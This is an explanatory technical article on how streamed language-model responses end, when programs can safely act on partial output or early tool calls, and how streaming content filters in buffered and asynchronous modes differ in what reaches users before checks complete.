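# Acting on a language model's output before it has finished: safety controls and their limits

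## How a streamed response arrives and how it ends

A large language model, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, writes its answers in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. It produces them one at a time, each depending on the prompt and the tokens before it. The software around the model can collect the tokens and deliver the whole answer at once, or it can stream them, which means passing them on as they appear. Partial output is whatever has arrived before the response ends.

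Providers stream mainly because waiting is unpleasant. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the company's servers by default generate the whole output and then send it in a single reply, whereas streaming lets a program print or process the beginning while the model is still writing. In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a model generating 50 tokens a second takes twelve seconds to write a 600-token answer. The last word arrives at about twelve seconds either way, but with streaming the first word appears within the first second or so, and most people then read along without minding the rest of the wait.

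With streaming, a model cannot take back a token once the server has sent it. It can correct itself later ("no, wait, that is the wrong folder"), but the correction arrives as ordinary text, after the words it corrects. By then a screen may have shown those words, a speech synthesiser may have spoken them, or a program may have acted on them.

A program can stream a response without taking on that risk, as long as it waits for the complete message before acting. Very long answers can outlast the time limit on an ordinary web request, so Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, requires streaming for such requests in its programming library, according to its documentation page *Streaming messages*. A helper function then gathers the pieces and returns the complete message.

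### Tools and who runs them

Displaying text on a screen is less risky than carrying out tool calls, which many assistants can also make. A tool call is a structured request containing a tool name and arguments. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything on its own. It emits the request, other software performs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation.

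Picture an office assistant with three tools. One searches the company's files and changes nothing, one deletes a file, and one makes a payment. The developer's own program executes all three after receiving the call, which makes them client-run tools. OpenAI's *Function calling* sets out the routine for such tools in five steps:

1. The program sends a request along with a list of available tools.
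2. The model returns a tool call.
3. The program executes code with the arguments from the call.
4. The program sends the output back in a second request.
5. The model answers, or calls more tools.

Step 3 happens on the developer's side, and so does any chance to refuse it.

Some tools, most commonly web search, run on the provider's servers while the response is still being produced, so the developer's code does not run them. In a sample stream published by Anthropic, the search request, the search results and the written answer all arrive in one response, and the stop reason (the field that gives the reason generation ended) comes at the end. A developer who waits for the stop reason can still block a deletion or payment that their own code would carry out, but the search has already happened.

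Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes an exception for when the model calls a provider-run tool and a client-run tool in the same group. The response then comes back before the provider has run its tool, so that the developer's program can run the client tool first. The only sign of the waiting call in the response is a request block without a matching result block.

### One response, event by event

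Suppose a user asks the office assistant to remove an old draft invoice. The provider sends the response as server-sent events, a plain-text format in which each event consists of a few labelled lines and then a blank line. The event that closes the first block of a response, for instance, takes two lines:

```
event: content_block_stop
data: {"type": "content_block_stop", "index": 0}
```

The names are Anthropic's. The whole response, modelled on a weather lookup in Anthropic's documentation, runs as follows:

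1. `message_start` opens the response. Its content list is empty and its stop reason is null.
2. `content_block_start` opens block 0, of type text.
3. Several `content_block_delta` events bring the text: "I'll delete", " the old", " draft."
4. `content_block_stop` closes block 0.
5. `content_block_start` opens block 1, of type `tool_use`, with an identifier, the tool name `delete_file` and an empty input. The client now knows which tool the model is calling, and doesn't yet know on what.
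6. More `content_block_delta` events bring the arguments as fragments of JSON, a text format for structured data: first `{"path": "/invoices`, then `/old`, then `/draft.pdf"}`.
7. `content_block_stop` closes block 1.
8. `message_delta` brings the stop reason, here `tool_use`, and a count of the tokens generated.
9. `message_stop` ends the message.

The program has received a request to delete the invoice, but nothing has happened to the file yet because the program still has to assemble and validate the fragments. After the second fragment in step 6, the client held the path of a folder, `/invoices/old`, instead of the path of the one file the user meant. Anthropic notes that its current models emit one complete key and value at a time, which the server then splits into chunks, so a client tends to see a pause and then a burst. The client would therefore normally hold the incomplete path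 only very briefly, but if the connection drops during the burst, it is left with the folder's path.

A hand-written client should handle `ping` events, which carry no content and may appear anywhere in the stream. It should also tolerate unfamiliar event types, because Anthropic may add new ones.

OpenAI's stream has the same structure but uses different event names. The table matches Anthropic's events with those in OpenAI's *Streaming events* for the Responses API, the interface OpenAI recommends for streaming.

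| Moment | Anthropic | OpenAI Responses API |
|---|---|---|
| Response opens | `message_start` | `response.created` |
| Block opens | `content_block_start` | `response.output_item.added` |
| Text arrives | `content_block_delta` (`text_delta`) | `response.output_text.delta` |
| Tool arguments arrive | `content_block_delta` (`input_json_delta`) | `response.function_call_arguments.delta` |
| Block closes | `content_block_stop` | `response.output_text.done` or `response.function_call_arguments.done`, and `response.output_item.done` |
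| Reason for ending | `message_delta` (`stop_reason`) | no separate event |
| Response ends | `message_stop` | `response.completed`, `response.incomplete` or `response.failed` |
| Something breaks | `error` | `error` |

Anthropic and OpenAI differ mainly in how they report the end of a response. Anthropic sends the same `message_stop` event whether the answer finished or hit a limit, and gives the reason in the event before it. OpenAI puts the outcome in the name of the closing event. It has no closing event specific to tool requests, so the sample code in OpenAI's guide checks the output for items of type `function_call`.

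### The end of a block, of a response and of a connection

A program reading this stream can meet three kinds of ending, and confusing them is an easy way to run half an instruction.

Once a block ends, no more fragments will come for it, so its text is fixed and can be passed to a parser. That text may still be broken. According to *Class ResponseFunctionCallArgumentsDoneEvent*, a reference page for OpenAI's Java library, the server sends the event that marks the end of a call's arguments even when a response is interrupted, incomplete or cancelled. The arguments can also be wrong without an interruption. In *Streaming events* for Chat Completions, its older interface, OpenAI warns that the model does not always generate valid JSON and may invent parameters that the tool doesn't have. It is also impossible to tell from a closed block what the following blocks will contain. In the invoice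 example, the text block closed before the tool call opened.

Once the stop reason and `message_stop` have arrived, the client knows that the model has stopped generating and why. The answer may still be incomplete. A response that hits its length limit also ends with a stop reason and `message_stop`, and Anthropic warns that its last block may then be an unfinished tool call. The task may also be unfinished. After a tool request, the program still has to run the tool and send back the result. In one mode of OpenAI's interface, a user can steer the model mid-response, which closes the response as incomplete and automatically starts a new one.

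The HTTP status code can't replace either of these, because a web server sends it before any content, and a stream that opens with a success code can still fail later. At busy times, Anthropic may send an overload error as an event inside the stream, where an unstreamed request would have received error code 529.

Of the signals that a response has ended, a closed connection gives the client the least information. If `message_stop` has already arrived, the closure adds nothing. If it hasn't, the client knows only that nothing more will arrive on that connection. It can't tell whether the server kept generating or whether a provider-run tool had already started. It may also not learn how much the model wrote, since OpenAI sends the token totals in a final chunk that may never arrive if the stream is interrupted.

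Under *Server-sent events*, the part of WHATWG's HTML standard that defines the format, a client stores incoming lines in a buffer and releases an event only when it reaches the blank line. If the stream ends before then, for example because the connection breaks, the client must discard what it has stored.

An earlier version of the standard required clients to dispatch whatever they held at the end of the file. According to a 2011 bug report on a mailing list of W3C, another web standards body, this meant that a client could mistake a partial, corrupt event for a final one after an interrupted connection. A change from August of that year, also in W3C's archives, introduced the rule that clients discard the unfinished event. Programs outside the browser can follow this rule too. The source file *System\Net\ServerSentEvents\SseParser_1.cs*, from Microsoft's .NET platform, quotes it in a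 comment and drops the unfinished event.

This protects individual events but not the message they belong to. Suppose the connection fails while the last fragment of the invoice path is in transit. The client never processes a partial fragment, but it still has the two earlier ones, which arrived whole and together read `{"path": "/invoices/old`. The tool call is incomplete even though every event the client processed was intact.

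Reconnecting after a stream breaks off does not retrieve the rest of the response. A browser's built-in client for these streams reconnects automatically and can send the server the identifier of the last event it received, if the server attached one. The sample events in Anthropic's documentation have no such identifiers. Anthropic instead has the program send a new request that includes the text received so far, and states that tool calls cannot be partly recovered.

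### Why generation stopped

Anthropic's stop reason has seven possible values. OpenAI's Chat Completions interface has a similar field, `finish_reason`, with four current values. Grouped by what they mean for the program, and with errors added, they come to this:

- Normal end (`end_turn` at Anthropic, `stop` at OpenAI): the model finished its answer. OpenAI also uses `stop` when the model has written a string that the developer chose as an end mark, which Anthropic reports separately as `stop_sequence`.
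- Tool request (`tool_use`, `tool_calls`): the model has called a tool, and for a client-run tool the program must now run it or decline to.
- Length limit (`max_tokens` or `model_context_window_exceeded`, `length`): the output ran out of room, possibly in the middle of a sentence or a tool call.
- Refusal or content filter (`refusal`, `content_filter`): the model declined or a safety filter stepped in, sometimes after part of the answer has gone out.
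- Pause (`pause_turn`, Anthropic only): provider-run tools reached their limit of rounds, ten by default, and the program can send the response back for the model to continue.
- Error: strictly speaking not a stop reason. The failure arrives as an `error` event or an HTTP error code, and a stop reason may never come.

Anthropic returns a refusal as a normal response with the success code 200, so a program that checks only for errors can easily miss it.

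The stop reason field can also be misleading when a framework sits between the model and the developer. Anthropic's Agent SDK is a library that runs the loop of requests and tool calls for the developer. According to Anthropic, when a run reaches its turn limit, the error result contains the stop reason of the last message before the limit, which may well be `end_turn`. Anyone who reads only that field will then think the run finished when it was cut off. Strands Agents, another framework, avoids this problem by adding its own values, such as `limitTurns`, but a program written for Anthropic's list won't recognize them.

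One sample handler in Anthropic's documentation treats any stop reason it doesn't list as a normal end and displays the text. That seems fine for text, but it would be a bad default for a payment, where an unknown stop reason should count as a reason not to pay.

### Completion signals and blocking controls

A completion signal is an event or field that marks the end of a block, a tool call or a response. It does not by itself prevent a program from acting on the output before the signal arrives.

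A blocking control is a check that an action must pass before it takes effect. If the check fails or gives no result, the action does not happen. Similarly, a safe-deposit box that needs both the bank's key and the customer's stays shut if the bank's clerk refuses or never turns up.

The invoice stream contained four completion signals (two closed blocks, a stop reason and a `message_stop`) but no blocking control. If the office assistant's program had been written to delete whatever path it held after the second fragment, it would have deleted the folder before the tool call's block closed, and the remaining signals would still have arrived on time.

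## What can be started before a response ends, and how much time it saves

Most early starts are less risky than deleting a folder when only half its path has arrived, and some save the user several seconds. The possible time savings depend on how long each part of an agent's run takes, where an agent is a program that lets a model call tools over several rounds. *TomasuLLM* (2026) calculates the total time by adding up the rounds. Each round takes as long as the model needs to write its response, plus the time of the slowest tool it called, since tools called together can run in parallel. Software can start the next round's calls early only by predicting them, because the model hasn't written them yet.

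*SPORK* (2026) reports that tools took up 16% of an agent's time on test tasks that query business databases, 19% on questions that need a web search, and 37% on questions that need both searching and reading pages. The database figure includes a simulated minimum delay of two seconds. Hiding all of the tool time would therefore shorten the work by 16% to 37%, although *SPORK* describes tool latency as dominating an agent's running time.

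### Five uses of unfinished output

The mildest early action is to show text as it arrives. If the rest of the response isn't what was expected, the program can erase or replace the text, but the user may already have read or copied it. A filter between the model and the screen reduces that risk but adds some delay.

Progress messages can also mislead. A sample interface in Anthropic's *Stream responses in real-time* prints "Using Read..." when a tool call's block opens and "done" when the block closes. In the documented order of events for Anthropic's Agent SDK, the tool runs only after the complete message has arrived, so the user sees "done" before the tool has started.

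A voice assistant can start talking seconds earlier if it passes each finished sentence to a speech synthesiser, but spoken words are harder to correct because a caller who has hung up won't hear the correction. Sending only a few words at a time increases the risk of misleading the caller, since the synthesiser might say "the total is four hundred" before the model has written "thousand".

Preparation means doing work that the rest of the response will probably need, such as opening a connection to a search service or loading a plotting library. Unlike speech, it can involve contacting other machines, but a wrong guess usually does less harm than a wrong spoken sentence. It wastes some memory and processor time, and may leave another server with an idle connection. Preparation still needs some finished output. For example, a program can't open a web connection until it has the whole host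 name (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2024, *Conveyor*).

The finished lines of a program can be run while the model writes the rest. Since a model can't take back a token, a finished statement won't change. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this fact in EAGER, a system described in *Executing as You Generate*. Its main difficulty is telling when a statement has ended. After the first line of a function's body, the text is already valid Python, but the next line may belong to the same function. In such cases EAGER waits for another token before deciding.

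If the response breaks off halfway, half the program has already run. The developer can clear leftover variables by discarding the session, but that doesn't restore deleted files. EAGER therefore goes back to running the program in the ordinary order when it finds a statement that starts a process, changes files or uses the network. It does the same for code that depends on the clock and code that the program assembles as it runs.

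This check compares names in the code with a list and passes anything not on it. By default, the list contains only modules from Python's standard library, so code that uses a data-analysis library to save a table to disk might well get through unless the developer adds that library. Sun and colleagues say that EAGER only controls when a statement runs, and they rely on a sandbox to confine untrusted code.

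Running a finished tool call while the model is still writing the next one can do the most damage. Suppose a user asks the office assistant to find a contract and pay the supplier, and the model writes a search call followed by a payment call. If the program runs the search immediately and the response then ends in a refusal, the program has wasted a query, which the search service may have logged. If the model instead writes the payment call first, the program runs it immediately, and the model then writes that it has picked the wrong supplier, the money may already have left the account.

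### Conveyor and partial execution

Xu and colleagues at Duke University said in 2024 that they were the first to identify partial execution, in which a tool works on the part of its input that the model has already written. In a closely related approach, the LLMCompiler system ran tool calls in parallel as soon as their inputs were ready, according to *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026).

Conveyor relies on a tool's developer to declare where a usable piece of input ends, because the software that serves the model can't determine this on its own. For a Python interpreter, a piece can end at a newline or a semicolon. As the model writes, a parser assembles the tokens into strings and keys and detects the start of a tool call. Conveyor then opens a separate process for the tool and sends it each piece as soon as it is complete. If the tool can't use a piece yet, such as the first line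 of a function definition, its process stores the piece until the rest arrives. The process has to be separate because Python's interpreter lock could otherwise make the tool and the model wait for each other.

Xu and colleagues ran six tasks 100 times each, with and without early starts, using small models on two consumer graphics cards. They wrote the tasks themselves because they found no public dataset of realistic ones. They define improvement as the old time divided by the new time, minus one, so the last column shows the equivalent share of waiting time saved.

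| Task | What starts the early work | Reported improvement | Reduction in waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen: plot a sine wave | a complete line of Python | 26.3% | about 21% |
| Search: look up three programs online | the tool's name | 35.8% | about 26% |
| Planning: a four-step plan with two web searches | a complete step | 38.8% | about 28% |
| Validation: check the arguments of a news request | the location argument | 376.4% | about 79% |
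| Database: read a small local file | the tool's name | negligible | negligible |
| Calculator: 200 × 701 | the complete formula | negligible | negligible |

The figures are a little rough. For the plotting task, Xu and colleagues also report an average of 3,918 milliseconds without early starts and a saving of 725 milliseconds, which is about 23% by their own formula.

The database and calculator tools gained almost nothing because they finish in a tiny fraction of the time the model takes to write the call. Validation gained because the model tended to leave the city or state out of the location, and Conveyor could stop it as soon as the bad value appeared instead of letting it finish a useless request. The 376.4% covers only the time needed to detect the error. Checking an argument early is the safest of the six, since no tool has to run.

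Sun and colleagues present running code during generation as unexplored, although Conveyor had done it in a plotting task two years earlier. Their tests were much broader, covering seven models and four benchmarks, and show how much the time saved depends on how the time spent writing code compares with the time spent running it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a fast model, finished plotting tasks in 903 milliseconds instead of 1,440, a 37.3% reduction. DeepSeek-V3.2 took about 28 seconds on a set of data-analysis tasks whether or not the code ran during generation, because running it never took more than about a quarter of a second.

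EAGER also saved time on failing programs by stopping the model at the first error, which cut one model's average time on them from 13.2 seconds to 3.3. On three of the four benchmarks, models then repaired the truncated program more often than the full one, by 2 to 44 percentage points. Sun and colleagues suspect that seeing the full program makes the model more likely to keep its original mistake. On the fourth benchmark, which tests knowledge of particular library versions, truncation mostly made no difference or lowered the repair rate, apparently because the missing lines contained clues to the right version.

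### Time saved against time exposed

Xu and colleagues also give a bound on the gain. Let g be the time the model needs to write its response in one round and t the time the tool needs. Then the length L of the round satisfies

$$\max(g, t) \le L \le g + t.$$

Total time is longest when the tool starts only after the model has finished, and shortest when the shorter of the two activities runs entirely during the longer one. The proportional saving is therefore largest when generation time g and tool time t are about equal, and it approaches zero when either is much longer than the other.

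Suppose a model takes 4 seconds to write a response, a tool takes 3 seconds to run, and the final answer takes another 2 seconds. If these steps run in sequence, the user waits 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 seconds. If the tool could start at the same time as the response, the wait would be max(4, 3) + 2 = 6 seconds.

To reach 6 seconds, the program has to dispatch the call within the first second, so that the tool finishes by the time the model does. If the call is ready only at 1.5 seconds, the tool finishes at 4.5 and the user waits 6.5 seconds. The model keeps writing until 4 seconds, so it can still refuse or be cut off at any point in the 2.5 seconds after the tool has started.

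| Call dispatched at | Tool finishes at | User has the answer at | Time saved | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 3.5 s | 6.0 s | 3.0 s | 3.5 s |
| 1.0 s | 4.0 s | 6.0 s | 3.0 s | 3.0 s |
| 1.5 s | 4.5 s | 6.5 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| 3.0 s | 6.0 s | 8.0 s | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| 4.0 s | 7.0 s | 9.0 s | 0 s | 0 s |

For a call dispatched at time d, the exposure is g − d and the saving is the smaller of t and g − d, so the exposure is always at least as long as the time saved. Dispatching the call earlier than g − t increases the exposure without saving any more time.

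Quick tools are therefore poor candidates for an early start. If deleting a file takes 50 milliseconds, starting it at 1.5 seconds saves only 50 milliseconds and still leaves the same 2.5 seconds in which the response can go wrong.

Whether starting early is worthwhile depends on how often responses fail in that window and how much harm a wrong start does. Suppose one response in 500 fails then, and the assistant handles 10,000 such requests a day. Saving 2.5 seconds per request spares users almost seven hours of waiting a day in total, but the assistant also makes 20 wrong starts. Twenty wasted search queries a day hardly matter, but 20 wrong payments would be unacceptable.

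For early dispatch to save time, the model must also write something after the call. In the invoice example, the deletion was the last block, so only the stop reason and the closing event remained, and dispatching at the end of the block would have saved almost no time. Early dispatch saves more when a response contains several independent calls, but such responses may be in the minority. According to *SPORK*, only 15–25% of tool calls on two common benchmarks could run in parallel with the call before them.

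### What agent software does now

Conveyor was a research prototype. Current agent software handles whole calls, and its makers disagree about when to start them.

Anthropic's Agent SDK runs tools after the model's message is complete, according to Anthropic's documentation. When one response contains several calls, the SDK can run read-only tools concurrently but runs tools that change something one after another, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*. Custom tools run one at a time unless the developer marks them as read-only. OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, runs all calls one at a time by default. According to its documentation, concurrent calls can interfere with each other if their tools share state.

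Version 6 of Vercel's AI SDK, a library for building AI applications, takes the opposite approach. Its source code shows that when a finished tool call arrives in the stream, the library parses it, checks whether it needs approval and, if it doesn't, starts the tool and keeps reading without waiting for the result. The library also delays the event that gives the finish reason until all the tool results are in, so that a user interface receives them in a tidy order. A developer who relies on that event therefore learns why the response ended only after the tools have run, which makes approval settings important. The sample code in Vercel's *AI SDK 7*, the newer release, requires the user's approval for a tool that deletes files.

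Another agent library stopped using early dispatch. A change to its code, *chore(agent): move tool execution after stream loop + add test*, delays tool execution until the program has read the whole stream. The accompanying test checks that the program is notified of every tool call before it receives any result.

CloudThinker, which publishes an open-source library for early dispatch, has requested the feature in OpenAI's Agents SDK. It says the SDK's runner waits for the end of the message. On 16 artificial workloads with 3 to 15 tools each, CloudThinker measured speed-ups of 1.20 to 1.50 times, with a median of about 1.28. It also claims to have roughly halved the median delay in its own product. These figures come from a company that promotes the technique, and workloads with that many tools suit it. CloudThinker itself advises against early dispatch for tools that take less than 50 milliseconds,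 and for tools that are not idempotent, meaning that running them twice has a different effect from running them once.

*Speculative Interaction Agents* makes a similar distinction for assistants that must respond in real time. Its system issues calls as soon as it has enough information but holds sensitive ones until it has confirmation.

### Making the call finish sooner

Another way to save time is to have the model write the call faster and still run it only once it is complete. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *SimpleTool* because they consider a partial function call "semantically meaningless". That seems too strong for a Python script, whose first lines can do useful work on their own, but it fits a payment call that has no amount yet.

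Much of a tool call consists of brackets, quotation marks and parameter names that a program could predict. SimpleTool trains the model to replace these with special tokens, which makes the output four to six times shorter. The model then writes the tool's name and all the arguments in parallel, so the time depends on the longest of them instead of their combined length. Shi and colleagues report that calls finish three to six times faster, and 9.6 times faster in the best case. A compressed model with four billion parameters took a median of 61.2 milliseconds to produce a call on a consumer graphics card.

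The parallel arguments can't take account of each other, which matters if, for example, the right amount depends on the currency. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much in *SchemaFill* by giving a model the correct layout of each response and having it fill in every value independently. Only 62% of responses on one benchmark, and 83% on another, matched what the same model wrote in the normal way. Their model lacked SimpleTool's special training, and a different value isn't always wrong, so this doesn't refute SimpleTool. In Shi and colleagues' own tests, accuracy rose slightly.

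SchemaFill avoids the problem by treating the parallel values as drafts. A small, fast model proposes them, and the main model checks every token in the usual order, keeping those it would have written and correcting the first that differs. At the model's most predictable setting, the output was identical to ordinary generation and arrived 3.73 times as fast on one benchmark and 4.05 times as fast on the other. SchemaFill guesses only text, and starts tools only after the whole sequence of calls is complete.

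In the worked example, if the model spends all 4 seconds of writing on tool calls, a fourfold speed-up cuts that time to 1 second. The sequence then takes 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 seconds, the same as with perfect overlap, even though no tool starts before the response ends. Early dispatch could then save at most 1 more second, down from 3 without the speed-up.

Many responses also contain explanations or reasoning, which these methods don't speed up. If only 1 of the 4 seconds is spent on the call, the time saved falls to about 0.75 seconds. The methods require control over how the model runs, so a developer who rents a model through a provider's interface can't install them and has to choose when to start for each use.

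### Choosing the moment to start

The table separates tools that only read from tools that change something because dispatching either kind early saves time in the same way, but the risks are very different. "Validated" means the program has checked the arguments against the tool's requirements.

| Use | Time saved | Cost of a wrong start | Earliest safe moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show text | most of the writing time, as the user perceives it | the user has read something wrong | on arrival, or after a filter where errors matter |
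| Speak text | most of the writing time after the first sentence | a spoken correction, which the listener may miss | at the end of a sentence, after any check |
| Prepare a tool | the set-up time | wasted memory, processor time or a connection | once the tool's name, and any address it needs, is complete |
| Run finished lines of code | up to the running time of all but the last lines | a half-run program in a disposable session | once the statement has clearly ended, in a sandbox, if it has no outside effects |
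| Dispatch a read-only call | the smaller of the tool's time and the remaining writing time | a wasted query, which may disclose its contents | once the call's block has closed and its arguments are validated |
| Dispatch a call with side effects | the same, and very little for quick tools | a wrong payment, message or deletion | after an acceptable stop reason, validation and a blocking control |

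## Filtering streamed text before or after it is shown

Developers who show text as it arrives often filter it first, usually with a smaller model trained to recognise unwanted text such as threats, copyrighted lyrics or customers' phone numbers.

A filter can check a streamed answer in two ways. In buffered mode, the software holds each stretch of text until the filter has passed it. In asynchronous mode, the software releases the text immediately, while the filter is still checking it. Asynchronous filtering is never a blocking control, because the text has already gone out by the time the filter reports a problem. Buffered filtering can be a blocking control, provided the software also withholds the text when the filter breaks down.

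### The two modes step by step

In NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from the chip maker NVIDIA, the `stream_first` setting switches between the two modes. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the toolkit collects 200 tokens into a chunk by default, and the filter checks each chunk together with the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk. In both modes, a failed check ends the stream with an error message.

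Suppose the office assistant is summarising a contract at 80 tokens a second. After 250 tokens it writes a supplier's private phone number, which the filter should catch. Each check takes 0.3 seconds. In buffered mode, the user's screen changes as follows:

1. At 2.5 seconds the first chunk is complete, but the screen is still empty.
2. At 2.8 seconds the filter passes the chunk, and about 800 characters appear together.
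3. At 5.0 seconds the second chunk, which contains the phone number, is complete.
4. At 5.3 seconds the filter rejects it and the stream ends with an error. The user keeps the first 200 tokens, which may stop in mid-sentence, and never sees the number.

In asynchronous mode, the same answer looks different:

1. The first words appear almost immediately.
2. At 3.1 seconds the phone number appears.
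3. At 5.0 seconds the second chunk is complete and the filter starts checking it.
4. At 5.3 seconds the filter rejects it and the stream ends with an error. The number has been on the screen for about 2.2 seconds, and it stays there until the application removes it.

NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* points out that the toolkit leaves that removal to the developer. The sample clients in NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* print each piece as it arrives and have only a comment where the check for the error should go. A program copied from them would leave the number on the screen.

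Buffered mode has a smaller gap at the boundary between chunks. If the phone number starts in the last tokens of one chunk and ends in the next, the overlap lets the filter check the whole number, but only after the first digits have been sent to the user. A developer could close this gap by holding back the last 50 tokens of every chunk until the next check.

NVIDIA timed 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first token took 0.55 seconds on average with asynchronous filtering and 3.68 seconds without streaming. The test didn't include buffered streaming, which at 80 tokens a second would need about 2.5 seconds to fill the first 200-token chunk, plus the time for the check. Later chunks hardly add to the wait, because someone who reads four words a second needs more than half a minute to read each chunk, and the model fills the next one long before then.

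### Azure, Bedrock and OpenAI Guardrails

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for running OpenAI's models, buffers output by default, so users receive text in chunks. If a chunk breaks the developer's policy, the service sends an error instead. Developers can also choose Asynchronous Filter, which sends each token immediately. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the service then signals a violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending text and stops the stream.

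*Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* (Zarfati, 2023) limited this option to customers who had applied and been approved, because harmful passages might reach users. Microsoft now offers it to all customers, with the same warning. It adds that its Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against copyright claims, might not cover protected material that the filter recognises only after release.

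One of Microsoft's sample streams shows how a client in asynchronous mode could mistake an early report for full clearance. A user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the model starts writing. In its first report, the filter rates the text as safe in the categories of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. In its next report, on the same stretch of text, it identifies protected material and ends the stream. The field `check_offset` is a better guide because it gives the position up to which the filter has finished all its checks. In both reports, that position is still at the start of the stretch.

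In the other sample, the finish reason `stop` arrives before the filter's last report. A client that disconnects when it receives `stop` would miss that report, which covers the end of the answer.

According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, an older page on the same service, Azure also returns text unchecked if its filter is unavailable or too slow, and includes an error message about the failure in the response. A developer who wants to withhold unchecked text has to look for that message before displaying anything.

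Amazon Bedrock, the model service of Amazon's cloud division AWS, has two modes for filtering streamed text, synchronous and asynchronous. In the default synchronous mode, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the filter scans every chunk before the user receives it. In asynchronous mode, the service sends chunks immediately and blocks only those that come after it detects inappropriate content. AWS doesn't specify how much text can reach the user before then.

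Bedrock also can't mask sensitive information in asynchronous mode. Masking replaces details such as a phone number with a placeholder and lets the rest of the answer through, so it has to happen before the text is sent to the user. A developer who changes the mode to speed up a chatbot could easily lose this protection without noticing.

By default, OpenAI Guardrails, a library that adds checks to calls to OpenAI's models, doesn't stream, so the user sees nothing until every check has finished. If the developer turns streaming on, the checks on the user's input still run first, but the output checks run while the text streams, and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that violating content "may briefly appear". The document offers no option to check each chunk of text before streaming it.

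Developers who use OpenAI's interface without the library wait longer. They can request moderation scores with an answer, but according to OpenAI's *Streaming API responses*, the scores arrive only after the model has generated the full output.

### How much gets out before the signal

At 80 tokens a second and about four characters a token, a model writes 320 characters a second. Azure's window of 1,000 characters therefore lasts

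$$\frac{1000}{80 \times 4} \approx 3.1 \text{ seconds}.$$

A delay of about three seconds is often tolerable when the user is reading the output. At four words a second, a user reads about a dozen words in that time. If the offending passage comes late in a long answer, the user may not have reached it yet, because the model writes much faster than people read.

Short answers get less protection. AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* puts the usual length of a conversational answer at 100 to 500 characters. Azure's window is at least twice as long as that, so the whole answer can be on the screen before the signal is due.

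The delay is too long for a program that acts on the text. A shell command is a line that tells the operating system to do something, such as delete a folder. A model writes a 60-character command in less than 0.2 seconds, and 16 of them fit into 1,000 characters. If a program ran each command on arrival, all 16 could finish before the filter's signal arrived. A slower model wouldn't help, because at 20 tokens a second the window lasts 12.5 seconds and the same 16 commands still fit into it.

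Buffering wouldn't make the commands safe either, because Azure's standard filter checks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, not for commands that delete the wrong folder. Tool calls need a separate check before they run.

### What deleting text from the screen undoes

Microsoft advises developers to redact text if the asynchronous filter flags it after it has been shown. Redaction hides the passage from anyone who hasn't read it yet, but by then a user may have read it, copied it or heard it spoken aloud, and a server may have logged it.

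The application should also remove the passage from its record of the conversation. Chat programs commonly send earlier messages back to the model with each new question, so a passage removed only from the screen could still influence the next answer or reappear in it.

Displaying text can also send information to other servers. Many chat windows display the model's output as formatted text, and if it includes an image link, they fetch the image from the linked server. The request reveals that someone has opened the answer, and the link may contain details from the conversation. Some applications also contact a linked site to build a preview. Deleting the image or link afterwards doesn't undo the request.

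For this reason, developers should treat rendering as an action with possible side effects. A program can show unchecked text as plain characters, with inactive links and no remote images, and format it once it passes the filter. On Azure, the program can use `check_offset` to see how much text has been checked, but the count starts at the prompt, so the program has to allow for the prompt's length. Even then, the program should load images only from approved servers, since a filter for hateful or violent text may not detect a suspicious address.

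### Choosing a mode and a chunk size

Microsoft recommends buffering for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and for applications that can't remove text once they have shown it. It suggests the asynchronous filter for internal development tools and creative writing assistants. There is also a strong case for buffering speech and any text that another program will act on.

In buffered mode, the chunk size determines how long the user waits for the first text. In a chunked asynchronous mode like NVIDIA's, it determines how long a violation can stay visible before the check begins. The table is based on a rate of 320 characters a second and excludes the time for the check. The 50-character interval is the default for Bedrock's agents, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*.

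| Chunk size | Time to fill one chunk | Checks for a 5,000-character answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 characters | 0.2 s | 100 |
| 128 tokens | 1.6 s | 10 |
| 200 tokens | 2.5 s | 7 |
| 1,000 characters | 3.1 s | 5 |
| whole answer | 15.6 s | 1 |

Small chunks give the filter less context. NVIDIA warns that chunks of 128 tokens may let through violations that span several chunks, and recommends 200 to 256 tokens for checks such as spotting invented facts. Small chunks can also cost more. AWS meters its checks in units of 1,000 characters and rounds partial units up. With three kinds of safeguard, a 5,000-character piece of code uses 300 units when checked every 50 characters and 15 when checked every 1,000.

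AWS describes a team of 15 developers whose coding assistants stalled because the checks exceeded the service's rate limit. Its figure of 1,500 checks a second looks too high, because each developer's model would have to write 5,000 characters a second. At 320 characters a second each, 15 sessions would produce about 96 checks a second, which is still a lot for one small team.

For code, AWS recommends checking the finished text just before a program saves it to a file or adds it to a shared repository. It argues that scanning the drafts adds cost without much safety. That seems right as long as nobody uses the drafts, but a developer watching the stream can copy a line before the check runs.

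AWS's sample code for this check splits each file into pieces of 1,000 characters with no overlap. A 40-character password at a random position has about a 4% chance of being split between two pieces, so the filter would check its two parts separately. An overlap like NVIDIA's would prevent this.

### Testing which mode is running

A filter that is switched on may still release text before checking it. NeMo Guardrails does this by default, whereas Azure and Bedrock buffer the text. A gateway, which is software that passes requests between an application and a model, can also change when text is released. Portkey's gateway runs its output checks after the stream has finished and attaches the results for information only. On its main routes, F5's product collects the entire answer and returns it in one piece, even if the client asked for a stream.

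Some filters also have a setting that reports problems without blocking anything. Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations* calls it annotate mode, and AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls it detect mode. So a warning in the stream doesn't prove that the filter would have blocked the text.

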